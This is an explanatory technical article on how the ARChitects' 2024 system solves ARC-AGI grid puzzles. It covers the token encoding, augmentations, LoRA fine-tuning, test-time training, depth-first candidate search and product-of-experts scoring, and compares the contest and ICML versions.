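# How the ARChitects' 2024 system solves ARC-AGI tasks: test-time training, augmentation and candidate search

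## The puzzles, the contest limits and the stages of the system

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI) is a collection of coloured-grid puzzles that François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published in 2019 to test machine reasoning. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples. In 2024 the non-profit ARC Prize held a contest on the puzzles through Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. A small team, the ARChitects, won it with an eight-billion-parameter language model that writes its answer grids directly, one cell at a time.

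Three members of the team, Daniel Franzen, Jan Disselhoff and David Hartmann, have described the system in two papers. *The LLM ARChitect*, their 2024 technical report, covers the program that ran in the contest (the Kaggle version). *Product of Experts with LLMs*, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, covers a revised system (the ICML version). The two versions have the same stages but use different training data and test tasks, so a score for one does not apply to the other.

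### An ARC task

A task opens with a few demonstration pairs, typically three. Each pair consists of an input grid and the output grid that the task's rule makes of it. Then comes a test input without its output, or sometimes two or three of them. Grids run from 1×1 to 30×30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours, which the task files store as the digits 0 to 9. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* gives about the smallest example possible (a slash marks the end of a row):

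| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Demonstration 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Demonstration 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

The one coloured cell spreads over the whole grid, so the answer is 8 8 / 8 8. Even in this small example, copying from the demonstrations would fail, because none of them uses colour 8 or has its coloured cell in the same corner. Real tasks have bigger grids and rules that involve ideas such as objects, numbers and geometry.

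The solver's grid must match the correct one in shape and in the colour of every cell. An answer with 899 of 900 cells right scores zero. The solver gets two attempts at each test input, and the last stage of the ARChitects' system is designed to use them well. Scores can end in a half. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), a paper on the harder successor benchmark ARC-AGI-2, defines the score as the fraction of test inputs answered correctly in each task, averaged over all tasks. If the 2024 contest used the same rule, a half point comes from a task with two test inputs, only one of which the solver answered correctly.

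The original benchmark, now known as ARC-AGI-1, has 400 public training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks and 100 private tasks that competitors never see. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* also lists a "semi-private" set of 100 tasks, which the organisers added in mid-2024 to test closed commercial models. Scores on the private set decided the contest. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), a paper on deep learning for ARC, ranks the private set as the hardest of the three original sets and the training set as the easiest. A score on the public evaluation tasks therefore does not translate directly into a score on the private ones.

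### What the contest allowed

Each entry was a program that had to answer all the private tasks on Kaggle's own machines within 12 hours and without internet access. ARC Prize (2024) defended these limits the day after the launch, when they were already the most common complaint. The main reason was efficiency. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and a program with unlimited computing power could search by brute force. Cutting off the internet made cheating harder and kept the hidden tasks from leaking. Cost was also a reason, since Kaggle's hosting limited resources.

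ARC Prize and *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, 2024), the organisers' technical report, describe the contest hardware as a single Nvidia P100 graphics processor (GPU), while Franzen and colleagues worked with two Nvidia T4s and a 16 GB memory limit. Both accounts are probably correct. The documentation of RAPIDS, a collection of GPU software libraries, shows "GPU T4 x2" and "GPU P100" as alternatives in Kaggle's settings menu, so entrants could most likely pick either.

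The ban on internet access excluded every model that runs only on its owner's servers, including GPT-4 and Claude. It also ruled out a method by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which had scored about 50% on public evaluation tasks that summer. According to *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, the method needed internet access to OpenAI's GPT-4o and more than 12 hours to run, so it broke both the internet ban and the time limit.

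For a team with an open model, memory was the tighter limit. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model fill 16 GB on their own. The ARChitects had to compress their model to fit it in memory, and they thought a larger one would have scored higher. Time was also short. Running 100 tasks in 12 hours on two cards left an average of just over 14 minutes of one card's time per task in total.

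The team also required the model to handle a context (the longest sequence it can take in at once) of at least 8,000 tokens, because the larger puzzles would not fit in less. In the team's encoding, a 30×30 grid takes 900 tokens for its cells and 30 more to end the rows. Three demonstration pairs, a test input and its answer make eight grids, which at full size take 7,440 tokens and just fit. A fourth full-size demonstration pair would push the total past 9,000.

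### Next-token probabilities and fine-tuning

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are usually words or pieces of words, but in this system each grid cell is one token. For the first cell of the answer to the small task above, the model might give 95% to "8", 3% to "0" and 2% to everything else (the figures are invented). To produce a grid, the program picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again for the next cell.

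The probability of a whole answer follows by multiplication. If *p* is the task and *s* an answer made of the tokens *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, then

P(*s* | *p*) = P(*s*₁ | *p*) × P(*s*₂ | *p*, *s*₁) × … × P(*s*ₙ | *p*, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given": each factor is the model's probability for one token, given the task and the part of the answer that comes before it. For the four cells of the small example, 95% at each cell gives about 81% for the whole grid. Large grids are far less forgiving. With 99% at each cell, a 100-cell answer has a probability of 37%, and a 900-cell answer about one in 8,500. The model has to be almost certain almost everywhere before a large correct answer becomes likely.

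The program can also apply the same formula to a finished answer, running the grid through the model to get its probability without generating anything. The ARChitects use the model first to find answers and then to score them.

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it. Training adjusts these numbers, which 3Blue1Brown's introductory course *Neural Networks* compares to tuning the dials on a very big machine. At each step, the training software compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next in an example, then shifts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. Pre-training does this first on an enormous quantity of general text, and fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, specialised set of examples. The ARChitects started from Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B-Base, an open model that Nvidia had pre-trained,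 and fine-tuned it twice.

### From puzzle to submission

The procedure has five stages. The first, the encoding, is used both before the submission and on Kaggle, because the model needs the same format whenever it reads a puzzle. The second ran before the submission on the team's own hardware, and the last three ran within the 12 hours on Kaggle.

1. Encode the task. The program turns the grids into a short string drawn from only 64 different tokens.
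2. Train the model on ARC-like puzzles. This happened before the submission, on a single Nvidia H100, a far more powerful card than Kaggle's. The team then uploaded the finished model.
3. Train it again on the test tasks, within the 12 hours. The hidden tasks come with their demonstration pairs complete, so the program can learn from those without ever seeing a test answer.
4. Search for candidates, also within the 12 hours. The program collects every answer whose probability under the model is above a cut-off, and repeats the search on rotated, reflected and recoloured versions of the task.
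5. Choose two, again on Kaggle's clock. The program scores each candidate under several such versions and submits the two with the best combined score.

Franzen and colleagues say the third stage, test-time training, took about 5 hours 20 minutes of the allowed time, which left at most 6 hours 40 minutes for everything else. They managed this only by splitting the hidden tasks in half and running the whole procedure on both T4s in parallel.

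The system never writes down the rule it has found. Other contestants had a model write a program that turns inputs into outputs, which they could check against the demonstrations before submitting its answer. A grid that a model writes directly can't be checked this way, so the system has only the model's own probabilities to judge it by.

### The contest result and the two versions

The ARChitects' official entry scored 53.5 on the private tasks. Another run, with a model also trained on 200,000 synthetic puzzles, scored 56.5 but finished after the deadline and did not count. Another team, MindsAI, scored 55.5. Its leader, Jack Cole, was the first to suggest test-time training for ARC.

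Franzen and colleagues wrote that they had secured second place, but ARC Prize (2024) announced them as the first-place winners, with a prize of $25,000. The ranking changed after the ARChitects handed in their report. According to ARC Prize's *2024 Code Submissions Closed* (2024), submissions closed on 10 November and papers were due on 12 November, but teams had until 24 November to publish their code. Only open-source entries could win. MindsAI was still ahead when the ARChitects handed in their report, but it then chose not to release its code, which made it ineligible and moved the ARChitects into first place.

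With 100 tasks, chance alone gives a score near 50 a standard error of about five points, so 53.5, 55.5 and 56.5 are hard to tell apart and the order of the top two means little. The gap to the next eligible team is harder to attribute to chance. Guillermo Barbadillo came second with 40, and the best score before the contest had been 33. ARC Prize had doubts about the private set, which had not changed since 2019. Entrants had made around 10,000 submissions against it, enough to allow some overfitting, and in 2020 teams using variants of brute-force program search had between them solved 49% of its tasks. OpenAI's o3-preview passed the contest record in December 2024, scoring 75% on ARC-AGI-1 and 87% with more computing power, though the contest rules would have barred a closed model of that kind.

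The contest model's training data included all 400 public evaluation tasks. This was within the rules and sensible for a team trying to win, but it left the private set as the only fair test of that model. For the 2025 paper, Franzen and colleagues trained a new model on Re-ARC alone, a program by Michael Hodel that generates new examples of the 400 public training tasks. The new model had not seen the evaluation tasks, so they could serve as a test. The contest model had also used Re-ARC, along with ConceptARC, 176 puzzles that other researchers had built around basic concepts. The synthetic puzzles in the late run came from ARC-Heavy, a collection that language models had generated.

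| | Kaggle version (2024) | ICML version (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Re-ARC, all 400 public evaluation tasks and ConceptARC; the late run added ARC-Heavy | Re-ARC only |
| Test-time training | One run for each half of the hidden tasks | A separate run for each task, always from the same starting model |
| Hardware for the first training | One H100 | One H100 |
| Hardware at test time | Two T4s, with a 12-hour limit | One RTX 4090, with no contest limit |
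| Main test | 100 private tasks | 400 public evaluation tasks |

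## Encoding the grids and training the model twice

### Writing grids as text

A language model reads one long sequence, so the program has to flatten each grid. It writes the cells row by row as digits and ends each row with a line break. The letter I goes before an input grid and the letter O before an output grid. The first demonstration of the small colour-filling task becomes:

```
I10
00
O11
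11
```

An end marker follows each output. For the test input the program stops right after the O, and the model writes the rest. Franzen and colleagues list 64 tokens in the ICML paper:

| Tokens | Number | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 to 9 | 10 | The ten colours |
| Line break | 1 | Ends a row |
| I and O | 2 | Open an input or an output grid |
| Begin, end and padding markers | 3 | Open the sequence, close each output, fill up short sequences |
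| The other letters, without i and o | 48 | Stand before the task |

The team's published models have slightly larger vocabularies. The model cards list 77 tokens for both the contest model, *Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B-ARChitects-Full-bnb-4bit* by da-fr, and the ICML model, *Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B-ARChitects-ReArc1200-bnb-4bit* on Hugging Face. Both papers mention small changes to the markers between models and runs, which may account for the 13 extra tokens.

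The original vocabulary had more than 120,000 tokens, mostly words and pieces of words. Standard tokenisers also often merge two or three neighbouring digits into one token, so the row 1000 might become "100" and "0", and the row 0100 might become "010" and "0". Moving one coloured cell would then replace one token with an unrelated one, and the model would have to learn which digits each token contains before it could compare two columns. Using one token per cell avoids this problem.

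Cutting the vocabulary from 120,000 tokens to 64 also saves memory. A model's embedding layer is a table with one row for each token. According to PromptLayer's *Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B-Base*, each row in this model has 4,096 numbers, so 120,000 rows hold about 490 million numbers, or nearly 1 GB at two bytes each. With 64 tokens, the table holds only about 260,000. The model also needs a table of the same shape to turn its result back into token probabilities, so the saving can be twice as large.

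The 48 spare letters come at the start, in alphabetical order, and are unrelated to the puzzle. Franzen and colleagues were surprised that the letters slightly improved the results. They guess that the model learns to use them as a "computational buffer" that influences every later token. But the buffer can't hold any work on the puzzle, because a model of this type computes each position only from the tokens up to that point, and the whole task comes after the letters. With the same weights, the letters contribute the same thing to every task, so they probably work more like a block of learned settings. The team also tried extra tokens between input and output, where they could have helped to process the input grid, but couldn't tell whether these improved the results.

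Shorter sequences save time and memory. Guillermo Barbadillo, the contest's runner-up, made the same point in *Iteration 12. Grid representation* (ironbar, 2024) while testing formats for a rival system. The ARChitects' format adds only 61 letters and markers to the grids in a task with three full-size demonstrations. NVIDIA's page *mistral-nemo-minitron-8b-8k-instruct*, which describes a sibling of the team's model, lists a context of 8,192 tokens, enough for such a task.

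Flattening a grid into text separates vertically adjacent cells, whatever tokens are used. In a grid 30 cells wide, a cell's right-hand neighbour is the next token, but the cell below it comes 31 tokens later. A vertical line is therefore scattered through the text, while a horizontal line remains an unbroken run of digits.

### Augmentations

Turning the grid on its side makes the vertical line horizontal. The team calls changes like this augmentations. Each one alters a whole task, including the test input, in a way that the program can undo. The system combines three kinds of augmentation.

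- **Rotations and reflections.** A square has eight symmetries: the original position, three turns, and four mirror images (left to right, top to bottom, and across each diagonal). Every grid in the task gets the same one.
- **Colour permutations.** The program exchanges the ten digits for one another throughout the task, with special treatment for 0, which is usually the background.
- **Reordering.** The demonstration pairs change places.

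A task with three demonstrations has 8 × 10! × 3! possible views, or about 174 million. If 0 stays 0, about 17 million are left. Many of these coincide when a task uses only a few colours, but the program will never run out of different views.

Franzen and colleagues state the assumption behind all this as

P(*s* | *p*) = P(φ(*s*) | φ(*p*))

where *p* is a task, *s* a possible answer and φ an augmentation. An answer is as likely to be right for the original task as the transformed answer is for the transformed task. P is the true probability here. The model only estimates it, and its estimates do differ between views.

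If loose objects in a task drop to the bottom of the grid, rotating every grid a quarter turn clockwise makes them slide to the left instead. The rotated rule still fits every demonstration pair, and the correct answer to the rotated task is the original correct answer rotated the same way, so the equation holds.

The equation is an assumption about how people design puzzles, and it can fail when the demonstrations are ambiguous. Suppose objects always fall towards a red bar, which is at the bottom in every demonstration but at the top in the test. A person who knows how things fall may prefer "down" to "towards the bar". If the task is rotated so that "down" becomes "left", "left" has no such advantage, so the two readings can have different probabilities in the two views. Most ARC tasks are clear enough for this not to matter.

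A model can be biased in the same way. Its training text contains many descriptions of things falling down, and the flattened format represents rows and columns differently. The model may therefore assign a lower probability to sideways gravity, even when the demonstrations clearly show it. Training on augmented tasks brings the model's estimates for different views closer together. Some differences always remain, and the last stage of the system uses them.

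### The first training

Nvidia made the base model, Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B-Base, from a 12-billion-parameter model. It pruned the larger model, removing the parts that mattered least, then trained what was left to imitate the original, a step called distillation.

The ARChitects tried several models and found this one the strongest. In the 2024 report, Franzen and colleagues trained it and a three-billion-parameter Llama on the same mix of puzzles. On 100 held-back public evaluation tasks, the full system solved 72.5 with the larger model and 63.5 with the Llama. The ICML paper shows a similar gap, but there the larger model also made more than three times as many passes over the training tasks.

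A larger model doesn't always perform better after test-time training. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) found that Llama models with one and three billion parameters performed about equally well after it. The ARChitects' larger model also took longer to adapt, at 51 seconds per task in the ICML version compared with 12 for the Llama model.

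Adjusting all eight billion parameters would have taken far more memory than the team's method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves each of the model's big weight matrices *W* as it is and adds a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

Low-rank adaptation keeps a weight matrix *W* fixed and adds the product *BA* of two smaller matrices to it, up to a scaling factor. If *W* is 4,096 × 4,096, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With rank *r*, *B* has *r* columns and *A* has *r* rows, so together they hold 2 × 4,096 × *r* numbers. The first training used rank 256, which gives 2.1 million numbers, an eighth of the full matrix. Only *A* and *B* change during training, and all such pairs in the model together are called an adapter. The team's adapter covered every layer, including the embeddings, where the team made each training step ten times smaller.

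The frozen weights can then be stored at lower precision. The team used four bits per weight instead of sixteen, which shrinks the model to about 4 GB. Akyürek and colleagues tested this kind of compression in their own system with a one-billion-parameter model, which solved 26 of 80 tasks with compression and 29 without it.

During training, the program gives the model complete tasks, including the answers, but counts its errors only on the output grids. A task's rule doesn't determine what the next input will look like, so practice at predicting inputs would not help the model much. The program also ignores errors on the first output, because the model can't infer the rule before it has processed one complete pair. For example, the grid 1 0 / 0 0 might fill with colour, flip over or stay as it is. From the second output onwards, the model practises working out the rule from the earlier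 pairs.

Most of the training examples came from Re-ARC. For each of its 400 tasks, Re-ARC has one program that generates new input-output pairs and another that can check them by solving the task. A generator for the colour-filling task would pick a colour, a grid size and a place for the coloured cell. Re-ARC can produce any number of examples this way, but they all follow the same 400 rules.

The other collections do add rules. ConceptARC and the public evaluation set have a fixed number of tasks, so the Kaggle models trained on each task 128 times, in a different view each time. ARC-Heavy was big enough for the models to train on each task just once.

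| Training examples | Official entry (53.5) | Late run (56.5) | ICML version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-ARC | 294,400 | 257,600 | about 480,000 |
| Public evaluation tasks | 51,200 | 51,200 | none |
| ConceptARC | 22,528 | 22,528 | none |
| ARC-Heavy | none | 200,000 | none |
| Total | 368,128 | 531,328 | about 480,000 |

(The 2024 report prints the late run's total as 531,318, ten less than its parts. The ICML figure is 1,200 passes over 400 tasks, counted in the same way.)

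The ARC-Heavy puzzles may not have caused the late run's higher score. The difference could be due to chance, and the late run also had fewer Re-ARC examples. Akyürek and colleagues had a language model write puzzle generators, and their own system did better after test-time training without the puzzles those generators made.

For the ICML version, the team also left out ConceptARC and ARC-Heavy because puzzles written by other people might repeat ideas from the public evaluation tasks. Training on Re-ARC took 98 hours.

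### Training again on the test tasks

The idea of training on test material comes from image recognition. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) wanted a classifier to cope with pictures noisier or blurrier than those it had trained on. Given a single unlabelled test picture, they rotated it by a multiple of 90 degrees, trained the network for ten steps to predict the angle, and then had it classify the picture.

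ARC tasks need no such substitute exercise because their demonstrations include the correct outputs. MindsAI was the first team to train on these demonstrations, and an early version of its system won the 2023 ARCathon, a predecessor of the 2024 contest. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* describes how the program removes one demonstration pair from the task and treats it as the test. Since the pair includes the correct output, the program can use it to correct the model. MindsAI adjusts all of the model's weights in this step, while the ARChitects train only an adapter. Akyürek and colleagues, who call holding out a pair "leave-one-out", made the method widely known in November 2024.

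With the colour-filling task, the ARChitects' program might build one training example like this:

1. Take the three demonstrations and shuffle them, say into the order 3, 1, 2. Leave out the test input.
2. Turn every grid a quarter turn clockwise.
3. Change colour 1 to 5, 4 to 2 and 6 to 9, and leave 0 alone.
4. Write the result as text, with the letters in front.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
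| Old demonstration 3 | 9 0 / 0 0 | 9 9 / 9 9 |
| Old demonstration 1 | 0 5 / 0 0 | 5 5 / 5 5 |
| Old demonstration 2 | 2 0 / 0 0 | 2 2 / 2 2 |

The last pair now serves as the test. Given the two worked pairs before it, the model assigns a probability to each token of 2 2 / 2 2, and the training software adjusts the adapter to make those tokens more likely. The next example changes the order of the pairs, their orientation and their colours, so a different pair may come last. Memorising the grids helps the model little, because the grids keep changing while the rule stays the same.

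Akyürek and colleagues tested both parts of this recipe on 80 public evaluation tasks, again with a one-billion-parameter model. Their full method solved 29 tasks. Without rotations, recolourings and similar changes, it solved 13. When they trained on single input-output pairs, with no other demonstrations, it solved 18. The model evidently needs training in inferring a rule from several examples, in the same format as the test.

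### One adapter for many tasks, or one for each

The Kaggle version trained one rank-64 adapter on each half of the hidden tasks, with four passes over the data. This took a little over six minutes of GPU time per task.

The program also limited the length of training examples. Barbadillo reran the team's notebook and reports in *Iteration 1. Architects baseline* (ironbar, 2025) that the default maximum was 4,224 tokens. Only two full-size pairs fit within that limit, so the program could not train on the largest tasks in full.

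In the ICML version, every task gets a new adapter of rank 32. The lower rank makes sense because this adapter has to capture one rule instead of fifty. The program trains the adapter for 64 steps on one example at a time, answers the task and discards the adapter. On an RTX 4090, a much faster card than the T4, training takes 51 seconds on average.

Franzen and colleagues had already tried an additional round of training for each task during the contest. It raised the score slightly, but not enough to justify the time. With 50 tasks on each card, every extra minute per task took 50 minutes out of the 12 hours, which also had to cover the search for answers.

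Akyürek and colleagues found a bigger difference. The model solved 22 of 80 tasks with one shared adapter and 29 with a separate adapter for each task. They suggest that ARC tasks interfere with each other because they all have the same format, so the model has trouble telling which rule belongs to which task, and the corrections from different tasks pull the shared weights in different directions. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of language problems with written instructions, the shared adapter did better than separate ones. Sun and colleagues also got better results by carrying the changes over from one picture to the next, but their pictures all had the same kind of damage. Sharing seems to help when the test items have something in common, whereas ARC's designers gave each task its own rule.

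Barbadillo later rebuilt the ARChitects' code to train on each task separately and ran it on ARC-AGI-2. The system had scored 7% with the tasks split into four groups and one adapter per group. In *Iteration 3. Ideal test-time training setup* (ironbar, 2025), four runs with an adapter for each task scored between 7.92% and 11.94%. That fits the other evidence, but in the same notes, runs that differed only in their random seed varied by up to 3.5 points, so much of the gain could be luck. Loading the model for each task took about 30 seconds. On the 2024 contest's two GPUs, the same delay would have taken 25 minutes in total, not counting training.

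## Generating candidate answers and choosing two

After test-time training, the program has to find two answer grids to submit. Greedy decoding, the simplest method, takes the most probable token at every step. It produces a single answer, which may not be the most probable one. Suppose the first cell is 55% likely to be blue and 45% likely to be red. Greedy decoding picks blue, even if that 55% is split among many answers with low probabilities and one answer starting with red has a probability of 40%.

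Random sampling draws each token according to its probability, so different runs can give different answers. An answer with a probability of 10% has only a 34% chance of appearing in four draws, and raising that chance to 90% takes 22 draws. Meanwhile, the most probable answers keep recurring, and each repeat takes as long to generate as a new answer. On a large grid, each draw requires running the model hundreds of times.

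### Depth-first search

The ARChitects wanted to list every answer with a probability above a cut-off *T*, without duplicates. All possible answers form a tree that branches at every token. Depth-first search (DFS) follows one path through this tree until the answer is complete or its probability falls below *T*, then goes back to the last fork and tries the next branch.

Multiplying hundreds of probabilities can give numbers too small for a computer to handle accurately, so the program adds up negative logarithms. A token with probability *p* costs −ln *p*, which is 0.05 for a 95% token and 2.30 for a 10% token. The ICML version uses *T* = 9%, which gives each answer a budget of −ln 0.09, or 2.41. In simplified form, the algorithm is:

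```
explore(answer, cost):
    if answer ends with the end marker or is too long:
        save it and go back
    run the model to get p for every possible next token
    for each token:
        new_cost = cost - ln(p)
        if new_cost <= -ln(T):
            explore(answer + token, new_cost)

explore(empty answer, 0)
```

The table shows the search for a three-cell answer, with invented probabilities and without the line break and end marker. The model gives 70% to colour 8 and 25% to colour 0 for the first cell. The table omits the other colours, which all fall below the cut-off immediately.

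| Path | Probability | Cost | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70% | 0.36 | Continues |
| 8 8 | 70% × 80% = 56% | 0.58 | Continues |
| 8 8 8 | 56% × 90% = 50.4% | 0.69 | Saves the answer |
| 8 8 0 | 56% × 10% = 5.6% | 2.88 | Abandons the path |
| 8 0 | 70% × 15% = 10.5% | 2.25 | Continues |
| 8 0 0 | 10.5% × 90% = 9.45% | 2.36 | Saves the answer |
| 8 0 8 | 10.5% × 10% = 1.05% | 4.56 | Abandons the path |
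| 0 | 25% | 1.39 | Continues |
| 0 8 | 25% × 60% = 15% | 1.90 | Continues |
| 0 8 8 | 15% × 70% = 10.5% | 2.25 | Saves the answer |
| 0 8 0 | 15% × 30% = 4.5% | 3.10 | Abandons the path |
| 0 0 | 25% × 30% = 7.5% | 2.59 | Abandons the path |

Greedy decoding would have found only 8 8 8. The program can safely discard 0 0 without computing the third cell, because adding a token cannot raise the probability. The search therefore finds every answer whose probability is above the cut-off.

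The list also stays short, because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1 and so at most 11 answers can each have more than 9%. The same limit applies to partial answers of any given length, which keeps the search manageable on large grids.

To speed up the search, the model stores its intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed, so extending a path by one token requires processing only that token. When the program returns to a fork, it deletes the stored results beyond that point and reuses the rest, including those for the whole task. It therefore needs to store results for only one path at a time.

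The other shortcut is to start from the best answer found so far, presumably one from an earlier view. The model can compute the probabilities for every position of a known grid in a single run, which is much faster than writing the grid token by token. The program then explores the alternatives that branch off from that answer.

A 10×10 answer has 110 tokens, including line breaks, and needs an average probability (a geometric mean) of about 97.8% per token to pass the 9% cut-off. A 20×20 answer, with 420 tokens, needs about 99.4%. Answers can reach these averages because the uncertainty tends to be concentrated in a few places. Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*, found that most grids written by their own, much smaller model had only a few uncertain tokens, typically where an important object or position first appeared. If the model is nearly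 certain everywhere else, an answer with three 50/50 choices still passes, at about 12.5%, but a fourth lowers its probability to about 6.25%, below the cut-off.

### Searching under 16 views

The ICML version runs this search on 16 views of each task. It uses each of the eight rotations and reflections twice, with different random colours and a different order of demonstrations each time. The Kaggle version used between 8 and 16 views, depending on the run. The program then converts each answer back to the task's original orientation and colours, and merges identical answers.

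An answer becomes a candidate if its probability passes the cut-off in at least one view. For example, the program misses a correct grid with a probability of 4% in the original orientation, but still finds it if its probability is 30% in the transposed view, where rows and columns are swapped.

Such differences arise because the model reads and writes row by row. In the 2024 report, Franzen and colleagues describe how the model gave a low probability to some answers with important vertical lines, while the transposed task was much easier for it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) found the same weakness in GPT-4 in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*. They gave it ARC tasks with clearly horizontal or vertical objects, and the same tasks turned by 90 degrees. GPT-4 did much worse when the objects were vertical.

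Changing the grid's orientation doesn't help with diagonal lines in the same way, since a diagonal remains a diagonal in all eight orientations. The ARChitects (2025) still had trouble with diagonal lines when they used an improved version of the system on ARC-AGI-2.

### How the search compares with other methods

For the ICML paper, Franzen and colleagues tested several ways of generating candidates on the 400 public evaluation tasks. Each method used 16 views per task and ran on one RTX 4090. Beam search, the main alternative, extends several partial answers in parallel and keeps a fixed number of the most probable ones after every token.

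| Method | Tasks with correct answer found | Candidates per task | Search time (h:min) | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 70.8% | 6.7 | 9:39 | 7.0 GB |
| Two random samples per view | 74.5% | 11.2 | 19:53 | 7.0 GB |
| Four random samples per view | 77.3% | 17.6 | 39:47 | 7.0 GB |
| Beam search, two beams | 75.0% | 15.9 | 29:33 | 9.6 GB |
| Beam search, four beams | 79.0% | 34.7 | 37:36 | 14.0 GB |
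| DFS, *T* = 20% | 73.5% | 4.9 | 5:58 | 7.3 GB |
| DFS, *T* = 9% | 76.0% | 9.3 | 9:32 | 7.3 GB |
| DFS, *T* = 0.5% | 83.5% | 84.7 | 80:56 | 7.3 GB |

DFS with a 9% probability cutoff took about as long as greedy decoding and found the correct answer to about 21 more tasks. Four random samples per view found slightly more correct answers than DFS, but took four times as long and produced almost twice as many candidates. Nearly all of the extra candidates are wrong, and the program has to score each one later.

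Four-beam search found the correct answer for three percentage points more of the tasks than DFS at 9%, but it used twice the memory and took about four times as long to search. Franzen and colleagues warn against reading too much into this comparison, because they ran beam search on different software that may have been slower. Unsloth, the library they used for everything else, has no beam search. They still expect beam search to be much slower overall, because it returns so many wrong candidates. After the final selection, both methods solved 71.6% of tasks.

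The advantage of DFS doesn't carry over to every model. Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues tried the same kind of search in their ARC-AGI-2 system, which uses a model of about 200 million parameters. With cut-offs of 10% to 17%, DFS ran two to three times faster than their beam search, but its results were significantly worse. With a cut-off of about 1%, it was slightly slower than beam search and still scored 0.5 to 1 percentage points lower. Beam search sometimes found correct answers to which the model gave a probability of only 0.1%, and scoring ranked some of these in the top two. DFS works best when the model is confident. Beam search has no minimum probability, so it may suit a model that spreads its probability over many answers.

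### Scoring each candidate under several views

By now the program has about nine candidates on average and can submit two of them. A model's most probable answer can be badly wrong, so it is risky to choose the two candidates that had the highest probability during the search. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used an exact search to find a translation model's most probable output, which was an empty translation for more than half of the sentences.

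Part of the difficulty in ARC comes from the order in which the model writes the cells. It must choose the first cell's colour before it has written any of the others, even if the right colour depends on the finished grid. It can't go back to correct a mistake, and the rest of the grid may then fit that mistake so well that the wrong answer gets a high probability.

A different view changes the order in which the model processes the cells. After a half turn, the first cell comes last, when the model has nearly all the other cells as context, and a wrong colour there may get a very low probability. The program therefore transforms each finished candidate into several views and has the model compute its probability in each. The ICML version uses 16 new random views, separate from those used in the search. The Kaggle version uses eight.

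The score is the product of the probabilities:

score(*s*) = P̂(φ₁(*s*) | φ₁(*p*)) × … × P̂(φₘ(*s*) | φₘ(*p*))

Here P̂ is the model's estimate, and φ₁ to φₘ are the augmentations that create the *m* views. This method is called a product of experts, although all the "experts" here are the same model. With invented probabilities for two candidates in three views, the product can give a different result from the sum:

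| Candidate | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 1.12 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.0315 |

A has the higher sum because of two good views. B's product is about five times as large because A has only 2% in the third view. The product favours answers that are reasonably likely in every view, but it can also lower a correct answer's score too much if one view is difficult for the model.

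Franzen and colleagues compared the product with the sum and with the lowest and highest probability. The first column shows results for the 400 public evaluation tasks, with DFS at 9%. The second column, from the 2024 report, shows results for 100 held-back evaluation tasks, using a model trained on the other 300.

| Score used to rank candidates | ICML version, 16 views | 2024 report, 8 views |
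|---|---|---|
| Product of probabilities | 71.6% | 72.5% |
| Lowest probability | 68.8% | 65.5% |
| Sum of probabilities | 66.6% | 65.0% |
| Highest probability | 63.5% | 66.0% |

The product is well ahead both times. The order of the other three rules changes, and on 100 tasks they are too close to rank. The product also came first with every other method of generating candidates in the ICML paper, from greedy decoding to beam search. In the 2024 report, choosing the two best answers without rescoring solved only 60.5% of the tasks.

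Another option is to count how often each answer appears. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* describes MindsAI's version, which maps the answers from different views back to the original task and takes a vote. Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues compared a similar count with a product over the eight rotations and reflections, using 177 puzzles of their own. The product solved 46.1% and the count 41.7%, averaged over five runs each. Both the model and the puzzles were different from the ARChitects', so this result is independent support for using the product.

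Franzen and colleagues conclude on their project page that these models are better at evaluating answers than at generating them. With the DFS threshold at 9%, the product ranks the correct answer in the top two for 94% of the tasks where the search has found it. But choosing two grids from about nine is much easier than writing one from scratch.

### What the theorem proves

Franzen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the product, based on a known result from Geoffrey Hinton's work on products of experts. Let P be the true distribution over answers and P̂₁ to P̂ₘ the model's estimates in the *m* views. The combined estimate is

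P̄(*s*) = (1/*Z*) × [P̂₁(*s*) × … × P̂ₘ(*s*)]^(1/*m*)

where *Z* is the sum of the bracketed term, with its exponent, over all possible answers. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The root and the division don't affect the order of the candidates, so P̄ ranks them exactly as the plain product does.

The theorem measures errors by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL(P‖Q), which is zero when the estimate Q matches P and grows as Q gets worse. If a task has exactly one correct answer, the divergence is simply −ln of the probability that Q gives to that answer. The theorem states that

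KL(P‖P̄) = average of KL(P‖P̂ⱼ) over the views + log *Z*, with *Z* ≤ 1

Since log *Z* is never positive, the combined estimate is at least as good as a single view is on average, and better whenever the views disagree.

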